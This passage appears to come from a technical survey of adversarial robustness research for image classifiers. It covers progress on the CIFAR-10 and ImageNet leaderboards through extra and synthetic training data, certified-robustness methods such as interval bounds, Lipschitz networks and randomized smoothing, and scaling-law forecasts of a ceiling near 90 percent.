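Summaries of the record often leave out the entries at 54.92%, 60.04% and 60.65%. The first added almost 2 points, the other two added about half a point each, and none led for long. The TRADES entry uses a slightly smaller perturbation budget than the other entries, about 7.9/255.

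All eight records after TRADES were set with extra training images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 87% to 93%. The trade-off that β controls therefore applies for a given network and set of training images, while better networks and more images improved both scores.

### Half a million unlabelled photographs

The KL term in TRADES penalizes the model only for changing its prediction under attack, whether or not that prediction is correct. Because the term does not contain the label y, researchers can compute it on unlabelled images.

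In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took extra training images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the much larger collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part. They trained a classifier to select 50,000 more images for each of the ten classes, and removed any that closely resembled a test image. They used an ordinary network to predict the labels, then ran TRADES on the original and new images together. In their tests, robust accuracy was 7 points higher than that of the published TRADES model, a gain they attributed directly to the unlabelled images. On RobustBench the difference is 6.5 points.

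Several further experiments support that reading:

- Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, so the images help only in combination with adversarial training.
- On a dataset of photographed house numbers, at a budget of 4/255, adversarial training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images with their labels removed gave 86.0%, and restoring the true labels gave 86.4%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the pictures themselves.
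- On CIFAR-10, 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of 500,000.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reached the same conclusion independently at the same time. In its experiments, unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have given. RobustBench now lists its best model at 56.03%.

### A larger network and many small changes

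The best score jumped to 65.87% in October 2020, when Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind found a better combination of existing ideas. They trained more than 150 robust models, mostly changing one thing at a time, and then combined the changes that had helped. They started with WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers, ten times the standard width and 36 million weights. Their final network, WideResNet-70-16, has 267 million weights.

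The table shows how many points of robust accuracy each change added. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) provides the figures for network size, which come from training runs twice as long.

| Change | CIFAR-10 images only | With 500,000 outside images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES in place of the original loss | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Averaging the weights over time | +1.4 | +0.7 |
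| A smoother activation function (Swish) | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Seven outside images for every three originals, instead of equal numbers | does not apply | +1.0 |
| WideResNet-70-16 in place of 28-10 | +2.7 | +2.8 |

An activation function is the simple curve a network applies to each signal between layers. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it for the finished model.

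With CIFAR-10 images only, the gains from the individual changes sum to about 6 points, close to the actual rise from 50.80% to 57.14%. Adding outside images helped much more than any one of these changes, lifting the starting network from 50.80% to 58.41% and the final one from 57.14% to 65.87%.

Gowal and colleagues also found a limit to how much this source could help. They ranked the tiny images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class, and took the top 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million. Robust accuracy was 57.29%, 59.12% and 58.89%, respectively. The final drop is no larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same training, so the last 500,000 images probably made no difference. Images further down the ranking are less likely to show a CIFAR-10 class.

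Gowal and colleagues relied on strong attacks to choose their training loss. One large network trained with MART, an alternative to TRADES, scored 71.08% against 20-step PGD, which would have been a record until 2024. The same network scored only 60.63% against the stronger attacks they used for their final scores.

### Patched images and generated images

Partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images starts to fall while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this problem robust overfitting, and it mostly doesn't occur in ordinary training. Rebuffi and colleagues showed that adding the 500,000 outside images eliminates it, which suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for adversarial training.

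A standard remedy for too few images is data augmentation, altering the training images to add variety. Several teams, including Carmon's, had tried the stronger forms with adversarial training and found no benefit. Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation helps when combined with weight averaging. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, worked best. Over ten runs each on the smaller network, it raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 57.50%, and the runs varied by only a few tenths of a point.

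Their explanation is that averaging the weights works like a vote among the network's recent versions, which helps most when those versions are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Without CutMix, robust overfitting makes each version worse than the last, so the average is worse too. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of this part of the work, supports this explanation by showing that, with augmentation, successive versions had the same overall accuracy but disagreed on individual images.

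Adding CutMix when training the large network with outside images raised the score by only 0.7 points, to the record 66.56%. On the smaller network with outside images, CutMix lowered the score by a point.

A different experiment in the same paper mattered more for later records. Rebuffi and colleagues took a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It had learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. They used it to make 1 million new ones and trained on these and the originals together. The results for WideResNet-70-16, with no outside photographs, were:

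| Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 with CutMix | 60.07% |
| CIFAR-10 and 1 million synthetic images | 63.58% |
| Both | 64.20% |

CutMix adds 2.9 points alone, but only 0.6 when combined with the synthetic images and 0.7 when combined with the outside images. It seems to supply some of the same missing variety as those images.

The gain from synthetic images is surprising, because the generator was trained only on images that the classifier also had. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the generator fills in the space between the training images. To test this, they took 10,000 images from each source and searched for each one's closest match among CIFAR-10's training images, its test images and the other images from that source. For CutMix, 84% of the closest matches were training images and 4% were test images. For the diffusion model the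 shares were 22% and 20%, so its images resembled unseen photographs about as often as they resembled its training images. The generator's quality also mattered, as two older kinds added only 1.1 and 1.6 points on the smaller network, against 6.3 for the diffusion model.

After March 2021 the record stood for about two years. Then Wang and colleagues' *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69%, on the same WideResNet-70-16 that had set the two previous records. Entries on RobustBench show how scores changed with the number of synthetic images and the generator:

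| Synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million, 2021 | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million, 2021 | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million, 2023 | 67.31% | none listed |
| 50 million, 2023 | none listed | 70.69% |

Using a hundred times as many images raised scores by 2 to 3 points in 2021, and they rose another 4 to 5 points in 2023 with fewer images. This is consistent with the 2023 paper's title, which attributes the gain to a better generator, but the leaderboard does not record how long each model trained, so some of the gain may have other causes. The small 2023 network also beat the 2021 record of 66.56%, set by a model that had over seven times as many weights and real photographs to learn from.

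Peng and colleagues' *Robust Principles* (2023) used a redesigned version of the same network, and again 50 million synthetic images, to add the last 0.38 points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images. Scores varied by about that much when Rebuffi and colleagues trained a smaller network ten times, so this record is weak evidence that the new architecture is better. The next record, 73.71% in 2024, used 300 million synthetic images and a larger network.

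### Progress without added images

Croce and colleagues mark the models that used extra data because it gives "a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". But the leaderboard's column for this covers only outside images, and it counts a model trained on 50 million synthetic images as having no extra data. The notes beside each entry make it possible to leave those models out as well. The best scores among the remaining models are:

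| Date | Network | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% |
| January 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% |
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% |
| November 2021 | WideResNet-34-20 | 57.71% |
| 2022 | WideResNet-34-10 | 58.04% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-34-20 | 58.09% |

The table omits a few small steps in 2020. The overall record rose by more than 5 points from October 2020 to 2023, but the best score without added images rose by less than 1 point in the four years after October 2020.

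The standstill looks slightly less complete if we count a model the leaderboard does not list. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% with CutMix, also without added images. There is little reason to doubt the figure, because their tests were as strict as AutoAttack and RobustBench's own scores for their other models agree closely with theirs. Including it makes the gain about 3 points, all of it by March 2021.

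The later entries also used smaller networks than the 2020 leader. Among models built on the same network, WideResNet-34-10, better training methods raised the best score by only a point or two, from 56.17% in 2020 to 58.04% in 2022.

Without added images, better losses, training settings and networks raised the score from 44% to between 57% and 60%. The remaining 11 to 14 points of the rise to 71% came with added images. This division is approximate, because a large network and a large set of images each raise the score more when used together. Still, the rise in the overall record after 2020 mostly reflects researchers finding more and better training images.

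### CIFAR-100, ℓ2 attacks and ImageNet

Gowal and colleagues, then Rebuffi and colleagues, ran the same methods on CIFAR-100 and against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. All scores below are for WideResNet-70-16.

| Test | No added images, 2020 | 500,000 outside images, 2020 | 1 million synthetic images, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 30.03% | 36.88% | 34.64% |
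| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 74.50% | 80.53% | 80.38% |

Extra training images raised scores in all three tests, by 5 to 9 points. Synthetic images worked almost as well as real ones against ℓ2 attacks, but on CIFAR-100 they produced only about two-thirds of the gain that real images did.

The later history of CIFAR-100 also resembles that of CIFAR-10. On RobustBench, the October 2020 score of 36.88% remained the best until 2023, when Wang and colleagues reached 42.66% with 50 million synthetic images. Without added images, the best score rose only from 30.03% to 32.52% between 2020 and 2024.

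ImageNet is harder to fit into this account. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench and found that the 30 ImageNet entries averaged 46.69% robust accuracy, with perturbations limited to half the size allowed on CIFAR. This average shows roughly what level the field has reached, but not which changes produced it. Added images may matter less on ImageNet because its training set is about 25 times as large as CIFAR-10's.

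The loss of clean accuracy that Zhang and colleagues described appears in all four tests. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate in the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 test, 7.6 points in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ test, 8.5 points in the ImageNet test and 17.5 points in the CIFAR-100 test.

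## 2018 to 2026: accuracy that can be proved

While Athalye and colleagues were breaking defences in 2018, other researchers began to publish certified accuracies, which no attack can lower. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 41.78%, compared with 73.71% for the best accuracy under attack.

Li, Xie and Li (2020) surveyed the methods of proof in *SoK* and sorted them in two ways. A deterministic proof is never wrong, while a probabilistic one has a small chance, such as 0.1%, of passing an image that an attacker could break. A complete verifier settles every case given enough time, while an incomplete one may fail to prove that a safe image is safe. On common networks, the time a complete verifier needs can grow exponentially with the network's size. Incomplete methods are faster, but unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no fast method can guarantee finding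 even a fixed fraction of the true safe distance on every network.

Researchers get around this limit by training or altering the network so that proofs about it become easy.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for every number in the image, from x − ε to x + ε. It then works out a range for every signal in the network, one layer at a time. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and two neurons:

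h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The most common activation function, ReLU, is max(0, ·), which keeps positive signals and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the correct class leads the other class by h₁ − h₂, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for this input. The label stays correct as long as the lead is above zero.

With a budget of 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. That puts h₁ between 0.6 and 1.0, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The lead is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and no attack within the budget can change the label.

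With a budget of 0.2, h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. The guaranteed lead is now 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the proof fails. But the input is still safe, because the lead never actually falls below 0.2. The calculation combined the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.3, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and x₁ cannot have both values. In this network, intervals prove safety only for budgets below 0.15, while the true limit is 0.3.

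A complete verifier can finish the proof by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If h₂ is zero, the lead is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4. If h₂ is positive, the lead simplifies to 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. The lead is above zero in both cases, so the input is safe. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so on large networks the verifier runs out of time.

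In an ordinary network, the ranges become too wide after several layers to prove anything. Certified training fixes this by computing the loss from the worst lead that the intervals allow, which pushes the network toward weights that keep the ranges narrow. Training with crude intervals produces better networks than training with tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimize.

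Training on intervals alone restricts the network heavily. Newer methods therefore mix two losses, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*:

loss = α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss on attacked images)

The first term overestimates the worst case and the second underestimates it. Raising α makes the network easier to verify but usually lowers its clean accuracy.

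### Lipschitz bounds

A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a network's class scores F have constant L, with changes measured as straight-line distances. The predicted label y then cannot change within a radius of ε if

F_y(x) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x) > √2 · L · ε

The left side is the margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up, which can be computed with a single run of the network. The factor √2 allows for an attacker who lowers the top score while raising the runner-up. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, any margin above 0.20 is enough to prove the prediction robust. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the factor is 2.

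When L is unknown, a large margin does not prove robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The second network, built to have L = 1, had a proved radius of about 0.24.

Calculating L exactly is intractable for most networks. The product of the layers' constants is always an upper bound, but it can be much too high. If the figure for each of 20 layers is 10% too high, the product is nearly seven times too high and the proved radius nearly seven times too small. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is exactly 1, usually by making the weight matrix orthogonal, which means it preserves the length of any vector it multiplies.

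This requirement excludes some of the most successful designs in machine learning. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with robustness proved at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Intervals and Lipschitz bounds need specially trained networks. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, can be wrapped around any classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image, labels the noisy copy, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that this label cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

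R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

The true shares are unknown because nobody can collect infinitely many votes. Evaluators instead calculate p_lower, a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds, and assume the runner-up gets all the remaining votes. The formula then becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_lower).

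*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a typical setup, with σ = 0.25, 10,000 votes and a 0.1% chance of error. If the correct label wins 9,900 of the votes, its true share is at least 98.65% with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹ of that share is 2.21, so the proved radius is 0.25 × 2.21 = 0.55.

Collecting more votes increases the provable radius only slowly. Even 10,000 unanimous votes would prove a radius of 0.80, and 100,000 unanimous votes would prove 0.95. A much larger radius needs more noise, which makes the picture harder to recognize. At σ = 0.25, the noise already has a standard deviation of 64 steps on the 255-step pixel scale.

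Most classifiers do badly on such noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them, while later work by Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and others first removes the noise with an existing diffusion model. They find the stage of the model's denoising process that matches the noise level σ, then use the model to estimate the clean image in a single step, because errors build up over many small steps. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as one classifier under the theorem.

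Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found a weakness in this approach. The cleaned images differ from real photographs, and the difference grows with the noise. They searched for noise that made the cleaned images especially misleading and trained the classifier on those images, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

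### The record at 8/255

Li and colleagues also set up a public leaderboard of certified accuracy. Unlike RobustBench, it copies scores from papers instead of testing the models again. Updates appear to have stopped in 2024, since it lists nothing newer and still labels a paper published at a conference that year as a preprint. The results for 2025 and 2026 below come directly from the papers.

The table gives the best deterministic result on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 in each year that set a record.

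| Year | Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Convex bounds | 21.78% |
| 2019 | Interval training | 32.04% |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with a cheaper loss | 33.38% |
| 2021 | ℓ∞-distance network | 35.42% |
| 2022 | SortNet | 40.39% |
| 2023 | SortNet with generated images | 41.78% |

The convex bounds of 2018 use a simple shape to enclose every output an attacker could reach. This shape is tighter than a set of intervals but harder to compute. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and tighter, linear bounds for the output. Its original version reached a proved score of 33.06%. One CROWN-IBP network with a proved score of 32.24% had a clean accuracy of 44.73%, less than half that of an ordinary network.

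Unlike the interval methods, SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, is a Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ limit, so its margin provides the proof directly. The CIFAR-10 version has only six fully connected layers. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) set the latest record, gaining 1.39 points by adding training images from a diffusion model.

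Most other work at this budget uses ReLU networks, and their record has hardly moved. The best result so far is 35.84%, from Melis and colleagues in 2026. Their comparison lists 35.28% for plain interval training, which scored 32.04% in 2019, before other researchers tuned it more carefully. Better settings for the old method therefore account for over 3 points of certified accuracy, and the newer methods add about half a point.

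Kaulen and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a broader test. Most papers publish one result per method, from one point on the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, so a new method can look better only because its result comes from a different point. Kaulen and colleagues automatically searched over the settings of four methods, with 300 trials per method on each test, and compared the whole range of trade-offs. At a budget of 8/255, all four performed about equally well, and the two oldest gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy. At the smaller budget of 2/255, the newer methods were clearly better.

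### The ℓ2 record

Certified accuracy has risen much faster under the ℓ2 limit, where the usual test radius is 36/255. These are the best deterministic results:

| Year | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 52.0% | none |
| 2021 | 62.6% | none |
| 2022 | 64.5% | none |
| 2023 | 70.0% | 35.0% |
| 2024 | 78.1% | 38.3% |
| 2025 | 78.3% | 40.7% |
| 2026 | 81.7% | 41.2% |

Lipschitz networks have set all the records since 2021. LiResNet, the 2023 leader, used residual layers, which add their output to their input. This made deeper networks practical. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) added eight large orthogonal layers to the end of LiResNet. It also trained on generated images, after removing the 20% that a separate classifier scored worst.

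*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to make a layer orthogonal that needs less computation. It also changed the loss so that training gives less weight to images whose margins are already large.

Until 2026, adding weights to these networks soon stopped improving their results. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) traced much of the problem to the computation that orthogonal matrices require. Earlier methods train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal or nearly orthogonal one at every step. LipNeXt starts with an orthogonal matrix and changes it only in ways that keep it orthogonal. It also replaces convolution with a shift that moves some of the signals at each position to the neighbouring one. On ImageNet, the version with 2 billion weights did better than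 the version with 1 billion.

Generated images also help here, raising the certified accuracy of one LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2%. The ImageNet record in the table was set without them.

This record looks less impressive given how small the radius is. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by one step of 1/255 gives a total change of length 55/255, more than the 36/255 that the proof covers. The standard ℓ∞ test allows every value to change by up to eight steps. Progress has been slower at 108/255, three times the radius. The best CIFAR-10 score there rose 7 points, from 49.0% in 2022 to 55.8% in 2026, compared with 17 points at 36/255. Both the interval and the Lipschitz methods have therefore improved most against the smallest changes to the image.

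Smoothing does better at larger radii, particularly on ImageNet. The table shows scores at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Year | Method, ImageNet | Kind of proof | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | probabilistic | 39% |
| 2019 | Smoothing with adversarial training | probabilistic | 45% |
| 2023 | Smoothing with a one-step diffusion denoiser | probabilistic | 54.3% |
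| 2023 | DensePure, smoothing with repeated denoising | probabilistic | 67.0% |
| 2023 | LiResNet | deterministic | 14.2% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | deterministic | 22.4% |

LipNeXt improved the deterministic record by more than half but remains far behind smoothing. The comparison somewhat favors smoothing, because its denoiser and classifier can come from much larger training runs on other data.

The smoothing figures are also less precise. Certifying an image takes so long that researchers usually test only about 1% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, as Hu, Leino and colleagues note. A score from 500 images can easily be off by 4 points by chance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 images, which widens the margin to about 6 points. The jump from 54.3% to 67.0% is too large for errors of this size to explain, but many smaller differences between smoothing methods may not be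 real.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the certified accuracy of smoothing rose from 60% to 81% within 2019, with the help of extra unlabelled images. The leaderboard has no higher score at that radius. Its best score there for a deterministic method is 69.5%, from 2024.

### Why proved scores are lower than attacked scores

At 8/255, the leading model scores 73.71% under attack, almost 38 points above the best proved score for a ReLU network (35.84%). We can divide this gap into parts using the teacher and student networks of Melis and colleagues. Under attack, the teacher scores 32 points below the leading model, which is a far larger network, and the student scores 5 points below the teacher. The student's proved score is less than 1 point below its score under attack.

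Unfinished proofs therefore directly account for less than one point of the gap. Even a perfect verifier could raise the student's score to only 36.69%, so nearly all of the gap comes from weaker models.

But the models are weak in large part because the proofs are loose. Making the student provable lowered its attacked accuracy by 5 points. The verifier could prove almost nothing about the teacher, and there is no evidence that it would do better on a network many times larger. Researchers use small networks in these tests partly because verification is too slow on big ones. A verifier that worked on the leading model might close much of the gap without any new training, since an unknown but possibly large share of that model's 73.71% attacked accuracy reflects true robustness.

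The balance changes at smaller budgets. At 2/255 the student scored 68.39% under attack and 65.08% in proofs, a gap of about 3 points. In a separate comparison at the same budget, the method with higher accuracy under attack had lower provable accuracy. CC-DIST, another distillation method, scored 69.97% under attack and 59.80% in proofs, while the student's method scored 68.38% and 65.20%.

The gap is also wide under the ℓ2 limit. The best deterministic score at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42) is 55.8%, while a model from 2020 reached 80.53% under attack at the larger radius of 0.5.

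### What can still lower a proved score

Certified accuracy is not subject to the corrections that have lowered scores on RobustBench, because a proof covers every permitted change to an image. A stronger verifier can only raise certified accuracy, by proving that the same network is robust on more images.

But both the proof and the program that carries it out must be correct. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues used formal verification software to check the reference code for GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method, and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

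Another problem is that power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early therefore gives an estimate that is too small. The proof divides by this estimate, so the certified radius comes out too large. Lai and colleagues warn of similar errors in two older kinds of orthogonal layer, whose approximations can leave the constant above 1.

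LipNeXt, the current ℓ2 leader, trains with 16-bit arithmetic and restores exact orthogonality only once per pass through the training images. Brau and colleagues point out that its guarantee therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. LipNeXt's scores deserve an independent check, which the leaderboard does not provide, although none of this shows that they are wrong.

Some proofs are correct but cover less than readers might assume. The leaderboard marks a 2020 entry on handwritten digits with a warning because the entry's proofs ruled out only the runner-up class.

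A proved score also applies only to the test images. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings based on results on those images. When the team chose settings using separate images, every method scored lower on the test images. The original scores are still valid for those 10,000 images, but they overstate the share of new images the same network would handle.

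### The cost in clean accuracy and computation

How much accuracy on unaltered images a network loses by being provably robust depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At ℓ2 36/255, the leading LipNeXt network correctly labels 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, only about 2 points below an ordinary network. At ℓ∞ 8/255, SortNet correctly labels only 54.84% of them.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. The ordinary classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* gets 88.6% before noise is added. Some of the loss of clean accuracy in published results was avoidable. With better settings, Kaulen and colleagues raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 6 points at a radius of 2/255.

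The three kinds of proof need computation at different times. Interval-trained networks take little computation to run but a long time to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the networks from one method at 2/255, and 1,585 hours for another. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the totals to 208 and 227 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of raising time limits to verify a few more images.

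Smoothing needs little or no special training, but certifying the prediction for each new image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the classifier, and of the denoiser if there is one.

A Lipschitz network produces an answer and its proof in a single run, so most of the computation is in training. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that one training pass through ImageNet took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors for LipNeXt, which has 2 billion weights, and 5.3 minutes for LiResNet, which has 51 million.

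## 2023 to 2024: scaling laws and a ceiling near 90 percent

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 71% in 2023, largely because researchers trained on more and better images, often with larger networks. Two studies then estimated how far the same approach could go by fitting scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Developers of language models had used such formulas since 2020 to plan training runs, but hardly anyone had fitted them to adversarial training.

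The two studies are not fully independent because they share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government laboratory.

### 320 models and an almost flat curve

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand hours of graphics processor time. The number matches the possible combinations of the settings they varied:

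- four sizes of WideResNet, from 36 million to 266 million weights
- two activation functions
- two training losses, the original one and TRADES
- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps during training
- 100 passes through the training images, or 400 with weight averaging
- CIFAR-10's own images, with or without 1 million synthetic ones

They then fitted a statistical model to 70% of the classifiers, and it closely predicted the scores of the other 30% from their settings alone. The most useful settings for prediction were the synthetic images, the training loss and the number of weights. Without synthetic images, the loss and weight averaging made a large difference to the score. With synthetic images, they mattered less and the size of the network mattered more.

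For the scaling law, Debenedetti and colleagues divided the range of training compute into 19 bands, took the best score in each, and fitted the curve

accuracy = C × (operations)^α

The exponent α was 0.01, with an R² of 0.76, so the curve accounts for about three-quarters of the variation. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A model at 60% would gain 1.4 points. Going from 60% to 71% would take about 20 million times the compute, although this number is very sensitive to rounding in the exponent. An exponent of 0.015 would reduce it to about 75,000.

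The 2023 model that scored 70.69% was no larger than the biggest of these networks, but it learned from 50 million newer synthetic images, while Debenedetti and colleagues used at most 1 million from 2021. Their flat curve therefore shows what more compute achieves when the training images barely change. They noted that scores rose faster with compute when they added the synthetic images.

Their best model scored 60.14%. When they repeated a published 2021 recipe that had scored 63.58%, they got only 59.92%, even after carefully checking the code and settings. On their scaling curve, that shortfall equals the gain from more than a hundredfold increase in compute, so small training details matter a great deal at this scale. They could not measure the usual variation between runs because one of the longest runs took over 16 days on four processors.

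### A formula that includes image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues, all at LLNL, varied the number and quality of the synthetic images. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on seven collections of images from three generators. Five of the collections came from a single diffusion model, which they ran for 5 to 20 steps to produce images ranging from crude to good.

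They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A value of 0 means no measurable difference. The seven collections ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Each network trained on between 5 million and 100 million images, nearly all of them used only once. The project took 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

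Their main formula, with the fitted values filled in, is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the loss is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Lower-quality training images raise E. They also lower B, so adding more of them reduces the loss by less.

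A straight line fitted to the same experiments converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The table applies both formulas to four cases, using the FID of the best generator (1.65) in the first three.

| Case | Loss from network size | Loss from number of images | Floor | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million weights, 100 million images | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 71% |
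| 366 million weights, 500 million images | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 74% |
| No limit on either | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 84% |
| No limit on either, perfect images | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives a score about 1 point higher than AutoAttack. The second row describes the model that set the 2024 record, which scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. This result is good evidence that the formula holds for moderate extrapolation, since the model had five times as many training images as any run used to fit the constants.

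### The 73.71% record

Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling laws to decide how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Training one of their networks takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. An ordinary language model takes 6 × N × D, with D counted in tokens. The first figure is higher because convolutional networks apply each weight at many positions in an image, and the attack steps multiply the work again. Since compute is proportional to N × D, doubling the size of the network means halving the number of images.

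Under the formula, model size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By that standard, the 70.69% model, with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws in three ways and reached this conclusion with each. They tested it by using the same amount of compute to train a network with only 79 million weights, which scored 71.59%. According to LLNL, the smaller network was trained on three times as many images.

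Setting the record took a larger compute budget, more than 10²¹ operations. The network, WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million weights. It was trained on 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them distinct, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Dividing the old budget better would have gained about 0.9 points of its 3-point lead over the 70.69% model, and the other 2.1 came with the additional compute.

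Another of their models, trained only on synthetic images, scored 71.7%, also higher than any model before 2024. Real photographs therefore seem to add little once the generator is good enough.

### Two forecasts

Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that accuracy will level off near 90%. The record model in the table is 16 points below that ceiling. Unlimited compute with existing generators would add about 10 points, and a perfect generator about 6 more.

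Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect images. That is nearly a billion times what the record model used, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. According to their formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network with a few trillion weights on tens of trillions of images, all 32 pixels wide. They conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and architectures. Their forecast applies to existing methods and does not rule out better ones.

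The compute estimate is uncertain, but no plausible correction would make the required amount practical. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, a classifier of small images would still need 10²⁷ operations.

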